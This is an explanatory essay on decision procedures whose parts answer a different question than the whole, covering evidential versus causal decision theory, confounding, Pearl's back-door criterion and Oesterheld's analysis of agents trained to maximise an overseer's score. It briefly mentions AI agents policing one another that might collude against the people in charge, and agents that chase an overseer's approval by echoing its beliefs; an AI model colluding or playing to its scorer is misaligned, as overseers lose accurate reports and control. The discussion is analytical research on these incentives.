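# Decision procedures whose parts answer a different question from the one the whole decides

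## How can the parts of a decision procedure answer the wrong question?

Many decisions are made by procedures with several parts. A hospital board hears a statistician's forecast and then decides whether to buy a scanner. A jury combines twelve votes into one verdict. In some software, one program acts and another scores the action. A *component*, or part, is any person, model, market or program that supplies an estimate, a vote or an action to a larger procedure. The *decision rule* is the fixed way the procedure turns these inputs into a choice, such as "take the option with the highest forecast" or "convict only if all twelve agree". The *whole* is the components and the rule together.

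Each component of a decision procedure estimates some quantity or tries to maximize it. A component can do this without error and the procedure can still choose badly, because the choice may depend on a different quantity. The procedure needs information about the effect of choosing each option. A component may instead supply a record of what happened when other people chose that option, or a guess at the figure a supervisor already has in mind.

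### Seeing and doing

The standard notation for distinguishing a forecast from an effect comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Statisticians write P(rain | wet) for the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, reads the vertical bar as "given that we see". If someone wets the grass with a hose, the probability that it rained is the same as it was beforehand, because hosing the grass doesn't affect the rain. The older notation can't express this probability, so Pearl writes it as P(rain | do(wet)), where *do* stands for "given that we do".

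Pearl evaluates an expression containing *do* by performing what he calls surgery on a model that has one equation for each mechanism. In his example, a multiplier sets Y to 2X, and an adder sets Z to Y + 1. To find out what happens if someone forces Y to 0, he replaces the multiplier's equation with Y = 0 and solves again. Z becomes 1, and X doesn't change. Someone who instead observes that Y is 0, with the multiplier still in place, can also conclude that X is 0, because an observed value is evidence about whatever produced it. Forcing Y removes that evidence because Y no longer depends on X.

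Let U measure how well things turn out, and let a be one of the options. The *evidential value* of a, E[U | a], is the expected value of U once we learn that someone took a. Its *causal value*, E[U | do(a)], is the expected value of U if an outside intervention brings a about, regardless of what would normally have led to it. An option is *causally optimal* if it has the highest causal value, given the information that the whole procedure could use.

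### The rescue example

Suppose that a firm has 100 projects, 50 of them troubled and 50 healthy. Managers can launch a rescue, which means extra staff and a new schedule, at a cost small enough to ignore. In the past they did so in 80% of troubled projects and in 20% of healthy ones. A troubled project succeeds with probability 0.3 without a rescue and 0.4 with one. For a healthy project the figures are 0.8 and 0.9. A rescue therefore adds 0.1 to the chance of success in either kind of project, and the firm's records should look roughly like this:

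| | Troubled projects | Healthy projects | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 16 of 40 succeed | 9 of 10 succeed | 25 of 50 (0.50) |
| No rescue | 3 of 10 succeed | 32 of 40 succeed | 35 of 50 (0.70) |

The firm asks an adviser how rescued projects fare. The adviser checks the records and answers, correctly, that half of them succeed, against 70% of the others. If the firm's rule is to follow the higher success rate, it stops rescuing projects. But the firm wanted to know whether it *should* rescue them, and for that it needs the causal values:

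- E[U | rescue] = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50
- E[U | no rescue] = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70
- E[U | do(rescue)] = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65
- E[U | do(no rescue)] = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The sums in both pairs of lines use the same success rates and differ only in their weights. Learning that a project was rescued raises the probability that it was in trouble from 0.5 to 0.8, so the evidential value gives troubled projects a weight of 0.8. Deciding to rescue a project doesn't put it in trouble, so the causal value leaves the weight at 0.5. If the firm follows the adviser, it gets 55 successes from every 100 projects instead of the 65 it could have had.

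Here a project's condition is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both which option people take and how things turn out. (The causal values above are right only if there is no other confounder, such as managers who rescue the projects they like and also work harder on them.) More data of the same kind would not help, because with a million past projects the adviser would report the same two figures, only more precisely. A cleverer decision rule would not help either if the firm had only those two figures. Suppose another firm's projects are all alike, and rescues disrupt the work, lowering the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5. Its adviser would also report 0.50 and 0.70. The first firm ought to rescue and the second ought not to, but no rule that uses only the two figures can treat them differently. The adviser has to supply something else, such as success rates for each condition together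 with the share of projects in trouble.

A well-known medical case has the same structure. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, retells a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 81 of 87 small stones (93%) and 192 of 263 large ones (73%). A newer, less aggressive procedure cleared 235 of 270 small stones (87%) and 55 of 80 large ones (69%). Surgery did better for both sizes, but its overall success rate was 78%, compared with 83% for the newer procedure, because doctors tended to use the newer procedure for the smaller, easier stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the remedy from the rescue example to these data, weighting each success rate by how common that size of stone was among all the patients. On the 1986 counts this gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the newer procedure, nearly the reverse of the unadjusted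 overall rates.

### Four mismatches

The rescue adviser conditions on an action that other people chose for their own reasons. Similarly, Pearl observes that economists estimate the effect of a tax using data from years in which governments raised or lowered taxes in response to economic conditions, whereas an official choosing a policy now wants to compare policies under the same conditions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe this mismatch in the automated systems that advise judges, doctors and caseworkers. Most of these systems predict an outcome from a person's characteristics, using records that pool people who received some intervention with people who did not. The institution then uses the prediction to decide who gets an intervention.

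This may be so common partly because evidential values are easier to estimate than causal ones. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that anyone can estimate an evidential value by watching similar agents choose. The direct way to estimate a causal value is an experiment in which an outsider assigns the options at random, but most advisers have only records.

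A different mismatch arises when a component assumes that its own input is decisive. A vote or a report is *pivotal* when changing it would change the final decision. On a jury that convicts only by unanimous vote, one juror's vote is pivotal only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven voted on what they themselves noticed at the trial, their votes are strong evidence of guilt. So "is the defendant guilty, going by what I noticed?" and "is the defendant guilty, supposing that my vote decides?" can have opposite answers, and a juror with real doubts may vote to convict because they are answering the second question. That can be good reasoning if the other eleven vote candidly. But if all twelve reason this way, eleven votes to convict no longer show that eleven people saw signs of guilt, and a court that treats each vote as a candid opinion will misread the result.

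A part of a decision procedure may also learn to predict another part's answer instead of reporting its own. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, models a firm that judges its workers subjectively. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the set-up. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and an employee can get a better one by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. If the employee's tests point to 10 but the boss is known to think the answer is about 6, an employee who wants the reward will report something near 6, which mostly repeats what the boss already thought. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay entirely to keep its workers honest, even though the pay was meant to make them work.

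Software can have the same structure. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that picks the action it expects an *overseer*, a component that scores another component's actions, to score highest. If the overseer sees the action but never the result, the score depends on what the overseer believes the action will achieve. An agent that maximises the score then chooses according to the overseer's beliefs, which may be inaccurate.

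A component can also go wrong by optimising its own move while holding the other parts fixed. Suppose two departments share one profit, which is 5 if both keep their old software, 10 if both switch, and 0 if only one switches, because their systems would then be incompatible. The head of each department assumes the other will keep the old software, calculates that switching would cut the profit from 5 to 0, and keeps the old software too. Each head has correctly calculated the causal value of switching alone, but the firm needed the causal value of both departments switching, E[U | do(both switch)].

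The departments share an aim, but the parts of a decision procedure can also have different aims. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses as an illustration, two isolated people would both do better if both cooperated, yet each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Whether it is a failure when neither cooperates depends on whose aims count as the aims of the whole. MacDermott and colleagues mention AI safety proposals in which several AI agents police one another. The designers of such a scheme hope the agents will *not* find the arrangement that is best for them jointly, because it might be collusion against the people in charge.

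### Two theories of choice

The standard throughout is causal optimality, which some philosophers reject for certain problems. On *causal decision theory* (CDT), a rational agent maximises causal value. On *evidential decision theory* (EDT), a rational agent maximises evidential value, or as Ahmed puts it in *Evidential Decision Theory*, "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories as almost the same formula. K stands for everything that the agent's act cannot influence. Both formulas average how good the act A would be under each possible K. EDT weights each K by its probability given the act, Pr(K | A), and CDT weights it by its unconditional probability, Pr(K). In the rescue example, K is the condition of the project, and the weight on trouble is 0.8 for EDT and 0.5 for CDT, as in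 the calculation above.

An evidentialist in charge of the firm could still choose to rescue projects. The figures 0.50 and 0.70 are what an outsider should expect after hearing what a past manager did. If the firm now decides to rescue every project in its next batch, that decision is no evidence that any particular project is in trouble, so the evidential values of the firm's *own* options become 0.65 and 0.55, the same as the causal ones. Critics sometimes overlook this. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, argues that people who chose by ordinary conditional probability would avoid the doctor to make it less likely that they are seriously ill. An evidentialist can answer that patients already know their symptoms, and that this knowledge may *screen off* the decision from the illness, meaning that the decision gives no further evidence about it.

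The theories do disagree in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice and set the prizes to match, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think exactly alike. In both cases, the act is evidence about something it cannot affect, and the agent knows nothing else that would cancel that evidence. According to *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price, 2011), the best-known argument for EDT is that everyone can know in advance that people who follow it will end up with more money in such cases. Causal theorists generally accept this prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their usual reply, that these are unusual situations which reward irrationality. Ahmed's deeper reason for favoring EDT is that, in his view, a person's decision-making is as open to outside influence as digestion is, so it is a mistake to treat one's own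 choice as acting on the world from outside it.

Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, charges EDT with "an irrational policy of managing the news", that is, choosing an act because it would be good news about things the agent can't control. He grants that many philosophers who understand the issues very well disagree with him. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis but think that Newcomb's problem does not prove his point, because other theories recommend the same choice for reasons unrelated to news. In their own example, a prisoner sees a red warning light and pays a dollar to rig the lamp, which makes the red light weaker evidence of coming torture but does nothing to prevent the torture. They admit that EDT recommends paying only under some contested assumptions about how people should reason when they may have lost their memory.

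This dispute is more about choice than belief. As Oesterheld points out, both camps agree that once an agent has acted, ordinary conditioning on the act gives the right expectation of how things will turn out. The causal theorist objects only to using that expectation to choose the act. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour go further in a proposal that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses. They suggest that both sides could calculate with conditional probabilities, and that they disagree about whether an agent's choice counts as an intervention, independent of its usual causes, or as an effect of those causes.

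## When does a forecast given an action equal the effect of taking it?

Whether a forecast given an action matches the effect of taking it depends on what the forecaster knows. In the rescue example, the adviser's forecasts misled the firm because the managers knew each project's condition and the adviser did not. An adviser who also knew the condition could have made separate forecasts for troubled and healthy projects, and these would have equalled the causal values.

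Call the component's information I. The component can supply E[U | a, I], and the whole needs E[U | do(a), I]. The two are equal when I screens off the action from every other cause of the outcome. Let K stand for those other causes, none of which the action can influence. Then:

- E[U | a, I] = the sum over all k of P(k | a, I) × E[U | a, k, I]
- E[U | do(a), I] = the sum over all k of P(k | I) × E[U | a, k, I]

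As before, only the weights differ. If I screens off the action from K, then P(k | a, I) = P(k | I), so the weights are the same and so are the averages. (The averages can also agree by luck, if errors in the weights happen to cancel.)

### The back-door criterion

Nobody can list every other cause of an outcome, so this condition is hard to check directly. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a test that needs only a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The reasoning goes as follows:

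1. Trace every path between the action and the outcome, ignoring which way the arrows point.
2. The action has its effect along the paths whose arrows all point forward, from the action to the outcome.
3. Other paths begin with an arrow pointing *into* the action, such as rescue ← condition → success. Pearl calls these back-door paths. They carry evidence from the action to the outcome, but no influence.
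4. An outside intervention deletes the arrows into the action, which closes every back-door path.
5. A forecaster who knows enough to block all the back-door paths gets the same result without intervening, because the only association left between action and outcome is the causal one.

The information I passes the test if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the action affects. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, a 2012 paper on causal diagrams, likewise states that seeing an action and doing it are interchangeable, given some observations, if those observations block every back-door path.

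Knowing a common cause, or a middle step in a causal chain, blocks the path through it, but knowing a common *effect* of two causes opens a path that was closed. Suppose that half of a firm's managers are cautious and, independently, half of its clients are difficult. Cautious managers always launch a rescue and the others never do. The firm puts a project on a watch list if its manager is cautious or its client is difficult. An adviser who doesn't know about the list can compare projects fairly, because half of the clients are difficult whether or not there was a rescue. But among the listed projects, half of the rescued ones have a difficult client and all of the unrescued ones do. An adviser who learns which projects are on the list will therefore overrate rescues, even though the forecast was sound without that information.

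A forecast given an action can also differ from the action's effect if the forecast uses information about something the action affects. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked, because a genetic condition is a likelier cause of the low weight if the mother didn't smoke. If the woman took up smoking, that would be evidence against the genetic condition, but it would not change the baby's genes.

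The test depends on the diagram being correct. Each missing arrow is an assumption, and Pearl points out that these assumptions can't be tested individually, although together they often have consequences that data could contradict. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) notes that if nobody has measured a confounder in the diagram, the forecaster can't block the path by conditioning on it.

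### Knowing what the decision rests on

The most direct way to pass the test is to know everything the decision rule will use. Every back-door path enters the action through one of the action's direct causes, so knowing all the direct causes blocks them all. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, state this as a lemma and illustrate it with an athlete who decides whether to shoot at goal. An injury makes her less likely to shoot and less likely to score. She knows about the injury, so she can learn the effect of shooting from her own record of shots and goals, sorted by health and position. Her coach can't see the injury, so the coach's figures mix the effect of shooting with the effect of being fit.

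The adviser has to understand what led the managers to act as they did, but not everything that makes projects succeed. A program that learns Go from the games of human masters is likely to have the information the players acted on, since the whole position is on the board. A program that learns to drive from recordings may lack some of what the driver acted on. In an example that Schulte and Poupart take from earlier work, the human driver reacted to the tail light of the car in front, which was missing from the program's data.

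A component can fail even with a perfect model of the world. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, simulated a physician who decides whether to give a drug after looking at a patient's hormone level, mood and wealth. A program that replaced the physician had an exact model of how the drug worked but, for privacy reasons, received only the hormone level. It did no better than picking treatments at random. Another program received both the hormone level and the physician's intended decision. It did better than every alternative, although the physician's own decisions were worse than random ones, because the intention was evidence about the patient's mood and wealth. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that a program loses nothing by ignoring the human if the human acts only on information the program has.

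The same method would work for the firm. In a modified version of the rescue example, a rescue still raises a troubled project's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4 but lowers a healthy one's from 0.8 to 0.7. Rescuing every project and rescuing none now both give 0.55, so an ordinary experiment would find no average effect. The firm could instead record whether each manager intends to rescue a project, then flip a coin to decide whether to rescue it. Among the projects that managers meant to rescue, 80% are troubled, and a rescue raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.46. Among the others, it lowers the rate from 0.70 to 0.64. Following the managers' intentions would therefore give 0.58 overall. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of experiment counterfactual randomisation and discusses how to limit the number of times a system has to ask a human.

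### When the information settles the choice

A conditional forecast can also be undefined because the adviser knows too much. If managers rescue every troubled project and no healthy one, an adviser who knows that a project is in trouble knows that managers will rescue it, so the probability of no rescue is zero. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory, as *Metatickles and Ratificationism* sets it out, the probability of q given p is P(p and q) divided by P(p). If P(p) is zero, this is zero divided by zero, so there is no conditional forecast of how the project will do without a rescue. The adviser could name any figure, and no past or future case would contradict it.

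The problem starts well before the probability reaches zero. If managers rescue 99% of troubled projects, the records of 1,000 such projects contain about ten without a rescue. The success rate among ten projects typically differs from the true rate by about 0.14, more than the 0.10 that a rescue adds. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the more an analyst knows about each case, the more plausible it is that no confounder remains, but the harder it becomes to find similar cases in which people chose differently. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a "philosophic difficulty" in even thinking about what would have happened to people who were certain to get a treatment, or certain not to.

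The *causal* value of leaving the project alone may still be well defined. Someone who understands why rescues work can replace the managers' rule in a model, as Pearl's surgery does, and calculate what would follow, but the records can't check that answer. To learn from records alone, the adviser needs managers to sometimes act differently on projects that look the same to the adviser, for reasons unrelated to how the projects turn out. In the original example, managers left 20% of troubled projects alone. The adviser who knows each project's condition gets the right answer only because whatever made the managers hold back had no bearing on success.

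This problem affects any procedure that acts on its own forecasts. If the rule is to take the option with the highest forecast, a forecaster who can work out which option will be chosen is forecasting the results of the other options conditional on choices that will not happen.

### When a biased forecast still ranks the options correctly

The whole doesn't always need accurate forecasts. If it only has to choose, it needs the options in the right order. Define the bias of a forecast as E[U | a] − E[U | do(a)], and suppose that a is causally better than b. The forecasts rank a first if and only if

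(bias for b) − (bias for a) < E[U | do(a)] − E[U | do(b)].

An adviser who is too pessimistic about every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The ranking flips when the difference in bias favors the worse option by more than the causal gap. In the rescue example, the bias is 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15 for a rescue and 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15 for no rescue. The difference of 0.30 exceeds the causal gap of 0.10, so the ranking flips.

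The ranking would not have reversed if managers had been less selective. Suppose they rescue a share p of troubled projects and 1 − p of healthy ones. The forecast for a rescue is then 0.9 − 0.5p, and the forecast for no rescue is 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecast for a rescue is higher as long as p is below 0.6. At p = 0.55 the adviser would understate the benefit of a rescue by half, but the firm would still make the right choice.

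Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that businesses often gain from using biased estimates of effects. A firm choosing whom to show an advertisement needs to know only whether the effect on each person is large enough to cover the cost. A biased estimate from plentiful records can get this right more reliably than an unbiased estimate from a small, expensive experiment. They also compare two models using data on almost 14 million users whom an advertising platform had randomly assigned to see an advertisement or not. One model estimated the advertisement's effect on each user, while the other only predicted who would buy *without* seeing it. At any given cost, targeting the likely buyers produced at least as many extra sales as targeting by estimated effect.

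That worked because the people likely to buy anyway were broadly the same people the advertisement influenced. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) explains when bias helps such rankings. It helps if it grows with the size of the effect, but it can reverse the order if it shrinks as the effect grows. The approach would be useless in the rescue example because a rescue adds 0.1 to every project's chance of success, however likely the project was to succeed without it.

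The firm can't detect the bias from its records alone. To know that the ranking is safe, it needs some outside knowledge of how selective its managers were and how much the projects' condition matters. Learning that the bias favoured the right option in one case doesn't help much. If managers had tended to rescue healthy projects, the adviser would have ranked rescues first whether they were helpful or slightly harmful.

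### What randomising does

The other main way to make forecasts match effects is to choose the action at random. A coin flip doesn't depend on a project's condition, so it leaves no back-door path, and the adviser doesn't need to know anything about the managers. It also gives every option a positive probability, so no forecast is undefined. Some schemes for paying forecasters occasionally choose at random for this reason.

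How much randomising the firm needs depends on what it does with the results. Suppose it decides a share r of its projects by a fair coin, leaves the rest to the managers, and gives the adviser all the records in one pile. The adviser's forecast for a rescue becomes 0.50 + 0.15r, and the forecast for no rescue becomes 0.70 − 0.15r:

| Share decided at random | Forecast with a rescue | Forecast without a rescue |
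|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One third | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Two thirds | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The pooled records rank rescues first only if more than two thirds of the decisions are random. Random decisions only dilute the bias, and they must reduce the difference in bias from 0.30 to below 0.10.

If the firm marks the random cases and the adviser uses only those, any share of random cases will do, given enough projects. The forecasts are then 0.65 and 0.55 whether the firm randomises 5% of its projects or all of them. With a small share, though, it takes longer to collect enough random cases. With 1,000 projects and 5% of them random, the adviser has about 25 rescued projects to compare with about 25 unrescued ones, and the unrescued ones will come out ahead by chance about one time in five. With 380 random cases the risk falls to about one in fifty, but at 5% the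 firm needs 7,600 projects to get that many.

Throwing away 95% of the records is sometimes wasteful. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) tested programs that learn by trying options, with and without a stock of old records. The programs that used the records lost least while learning when the bias in them was small, but starting from nothing was better when the bias was large. The firm faces the same trade-off. At p = 0.55, 10,000 ordinary records would almost always give the right ranking, which is much better than 50 coin flips, but at p = 0.8 they would almost always give the wrong one.

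Randomising also has drawbacks. In the rescue example, each coin flip yields 0.05 fewer successes on average than always rescuing, though no fewer than what the managers were already doing. In other settings, randomising may be impossible. Fernández-Loría and Provost point out that nobody can force workers to change jobs at random to learn which jobs help a career. For problems with a predictor, MacDermott and colleagues add the requirement that nobody can foresee the coin flip, because a predictor who anticipates the assignment could set the prizes to match it, and the correlation would return.

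### The tickle defence

The screening-off condition also matters in the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Some evidentialists think it nearly always holds when agents consider their own actions. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the argument with an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking is harmless. Evidential theory seems to imply that people who enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking is a sign of the gene. Ellery Eells replied that the gene can influence a rational person's choice only through that person's beliefs and desires. People who know their own beliefs and desires already have any evidence about the gene that the choice would give them, so they may as well smoke.

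Suppose half of all people have the gene, and 80% of those with it and 20% of those without it crave cigarettes. Of those who crave them, 90% smoke, as do 10% of those who don't. An observer who sees only who smokes should put the chance of the gene at 0.74 for a smoker and 0.26 for a non-smoker. But a woman who notices her own craving should put it at 0.8 before she decides, and it stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes.

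Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after a story in which the agent feels a tickle in a finger whenever the good outcome is already in place. Eells's "metatickle" is the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which is supposed to be available even when there is no tickle. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and that by then they know almost as much about what they will do as they will after doing it.

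David Lewis objected that this covers only fully rational people with full self-knowledge. Others may act partly on influences besides their beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that a comparison of two theories should look at agents who can follow them. That seems fair for judging the theories, but it offers little help to anyone who has to rely on real people. Schulte and Poupart make a similar assumption about software when they write that "an agent is transparent to itself". The assumption fails for an athlete who hasn't noticed that she is tired, which leaves her in the same position as her coach.

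Brian Skyrms questioned whether deliberation ever reaches the point that Eells and Jeffrey describe. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. While agents are undecided, their choice is still strong evidence about what the closed box holds, so they lean towards taking it alone. As they become surer, the evidence weakens, and the extra $1,000 gives them more reason to take both. In Skyrms's model, many agents get stuck where these two considerations balance, almost sure that they will take one box. Huttegger replies that they have no reason to stop deliberating there, since their act is still evidence and they can learn more about their own motives. If they continue, they end up taking both boxes, as causal theory recommends.

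Khan shows that this repair doesn't work in every case. In Death in Damascus, Tereza must either stay in Damascus or pay a small cost to flee to Aleppo, and Death has very probably predicted where she will be. Simple evidential theory recommends staying, which saves the cost. On causal theory, whichever city she leans towards, the other begins to look safer. Huttegger's kind of deliberation makes the two theories agree here only under certain assumptions about how her growing self-knowledge changes her probabilities, and Khan finds those assumptions questionable.

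Stern describes a case that self-knowledge can't fix. If the predictor tracks both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will follow it, someone who has noticed an inclination to take one box still learns something about the prediction by acting on it or against it. Another difficulty arises if an agent's beliefs, desires and decision theory together settle what they will do. The other act then has probability zero, so the agent can't compare the two acts by conditioning. Huttegger handles this by using the values that the forecasts approach as the probability shrinks toward zero. In the smoking example, the defence works without these difficulties because 10% of the people who crave cigarettes don't smoke, for reasons unconnected with the gene.

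Even if the defence succeeds for an agent thinking alone, it does not extend to an adviser. Huttegger quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that a person's present choice is irrelevant to the past *for that person*, but that to someone else it can "serve as a sign of the past". It can therefore be such a sign to an adviser. Suppose the gene gives people a 50% chance of cancer and everyone else has a 10% chance. The woman who notices her craving puts her own risk at 42%, whatever she does. An adviser who can't see the craving will forecast a risk of 40% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't, and both forecasts are correct on the adviser's evidence. Evidential theory lets her smoke if she reasons for herself, but if she picks the option with the better forecast from the adviser, she gives up smoking, which she enjoys, to avoid a risk that her choice doesn't affect.

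She has to tell the adviser about the craving before the adviser makes the two forecasts, or ask for separate forecasts for people with and without it. Thinking harder about her motives afterwards can't correct the forecasts, because the adviser has already averaged over both groups. The firm's managers could likewise tell the adviser what they know about each project. If they can't say what influenced their decision, the adviser can only use the coin.

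## If one part acts and another scores it, whose decision theory governs?

The adviser in the rescue example only made forecasts, and the firm made the choice. In other procedures, one component chooses and another scores the choice. For example, a salesperson closes a deal and a manager decides the bonus. In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, a program acts, an overseer gives it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The program's designers want good results, but training pushes it towards high rewards, so its behaviour depends heavily on how the overseer sets them.

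Oesterheld analyses an overseer who sincerely tries to score how well things turned out. Let o be what the overseer observes after the agent takes action a. The overseer can set the score R in two ways:

- R = E[U | a, o], which treats the action as evidence about everything connected with it
- R = E[U | do(a), o], which treats the action as an outside intervention

The agent faces a similar choice. It can pick the action with the highest E[R | a], as EDT recommends, or the highest E[R | do(a)], as CDT recommends. The agent and the part that scores it may therefore follow different decision theories.

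An overseer who accepts causal decision theory agrees that E[U | a, o] is the accurate estimate once the agent has acted. But the agent anticipates the scores when it chooses, so accurate scores may lead it to choose as an evidentialist would. To get causal choices, the overseer may have to give scores that she considers inaccurate.

### Newcomb's problem

The two theories come apart in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. The agent may take either a closed box alone or that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The closed box already contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential values are:

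- E[U | one box] = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- E[U | both boxes] = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

For the causal values, let p be the probability that the closed box is full. The agent's choice comes too late to affect it:

- E[U | do(one box)] = p × $1,000,000
- E[U | do(both boxes)] = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is, so it is causally optimal, even though agents who take one box usually end up with far more money. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) attributes the apparent paradox to the conflict between these two arguments, each of which seems valid.

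Some doubt that Newcomb's problem could arise for a rational agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) challenges those who think the problem refutes evidential decision theory to describe a complete case and explain how a rational agent could come to hold the required probabilities. Software may come closer than people to meeting this challenge. Oesterheld points out that such problems are easy to set up for programs, because their source code can be copied and a predictor could run the copy.

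### The eight combinations

Suppose the overseer sees how much money the agent won. The score then equals that amount whichever theory the overseer follows, because knowing the action adds nothing to the count. The agent's theory therefore determines the choice. An agent that follows EDT expects a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so it takes one. An agent that follows CDT reasons that the second box adds 1,000 to the score whatever the first box contains, so it takes both.

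Now suppose that the winnings go into an investment that the overseer never sees, so the overseer knows only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who follows EDT scores one box at 900,000 and both at 101,000, regardless of what was in the closed box. Even an agent that follows CDT will take one box, because doing so *causes* the higher score. An overseer who follows CDT, and who thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty, scores one box at 500,000 and both at 501,000, so an agent that follows either theory will take both.

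| Agent follows | Overseer follows | Overseer sees the winnings | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The agent's decision theory governs if the overseer sees the outcome, but the overseer's theory governs if the overseer sees only the action. A designer who wants causally optimal choices therefore needs an agent that uses causal decision theory in the first case and an overseer that uses it in the second.

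### Why the result holds

Oesterheld's proof relies mainly on the law of total expectation. By this law, your current estimate equals the average of the estimates you might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an evidential agent that takes one box expects the overseer to count $1,000,000 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. The average score is 900,000, which is also the agent's own estimate of its winnings. When the agent and the overseer follow the same decision theory, this law is enough to show that the whole system follows that theory too.

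When their theories differ, the proof needs another step. For a causal agent and an evidential overseer who sees the winnings, it runs:

- E[R | do(a)] = the sum over all o of P(o | do(a)) × E[U | a, o]
- = the sum over all o of P(o | do(a)) × E[U | do(a), o]
- = E[U | do(a)]

The second line replaces a with do(a) inside the overseer's estimate. This is valid because o already determines how well things went, however the overseer treats the action. The third line applies the law of total expectation. The proof for an evidential agent and a causal overseer makes the same replacement in reverse.

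A causal overseer that sees only the action assigns the fixed score E[U | do(a)] to each action a. An evidential agent expects to receive that score if it takes a, so it picks the action with the highest causal value.

For a causal agent and an evidential overseer, Oesterheld uses the second rule of Pearl's *do*-calculus, which allows do(a) and a to be swapped when no back-door path connects the action to the quantity being predicted. A back-door path connects the choice to the money, U, through whatever the predictor relied on. But the overseer never sees the money, so the path doesn't reach the score, R. So E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a] = E[U | a], and the causal agent does what EDT recommends.

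### When the overseer knows something more

The model also allows the overseer to have extra information e, such as details of what the designers value that they couldn't write into the agent. If the overseer sees only the action, the proof assumes that e is independent of the action. An evidential agent with a causal overseer expects the first of these sums, and the proof needs it to equal the second:

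- E[R | a] = the sum over all e of P(e | a) × E[U | do(a), e]
- E[U | do(a)] = the sum over all e of P(e) × E[U | do(a), e]

Suppose that someone tips off the overseer about the contents of the closed box, and that such tips are right 70% of the time. The overseer still never sees the winnings. But the tip is evidence about the contents, and the contents are correlated with the choice, so P(e | a) no longer equals P(e). A causal overseer who would otherwise think the box equally likely to be full or empty now scores one box at 700,000 after hearing "full" and at 300,000 after hearing "empty", and adds 1,000 if the agent takes both. When the agent takes one box, the tip is "full" 66% of the time. When it takes both, the figure is 34%. The evidential agent therefore expects these scores:

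- one box: 0.66 × 700,000 + 0.34 × 300,000 = 564,000
- both boxes: 0.34 × 700,000 + 0.66 × 300,000 + 1,000 = 437,000

The agent takes one box, contrary to the overseer's decision theory. Even a tip that is right only 52% of the time would have the same effect, because the sum at stake is so large.

With the tip, the overseer draws on the action and also on partial information about the world. Oesterheld leaves such mixed cases open, and they have no simple rule. Suppose that the transparent box holds $200,000 instead of $1,000, and that everyone starts out thinking the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. The result then depends on how accurate the tip is:

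| Tip is right | EDT agent, CDT overseer | CDT agent, EDT overseer | Theory that prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Both boxes | One box | The overseer's |
| 95% | One box | One box | EDT, whoever follows it |
| 99% | One box | Both boxes | The agent's |

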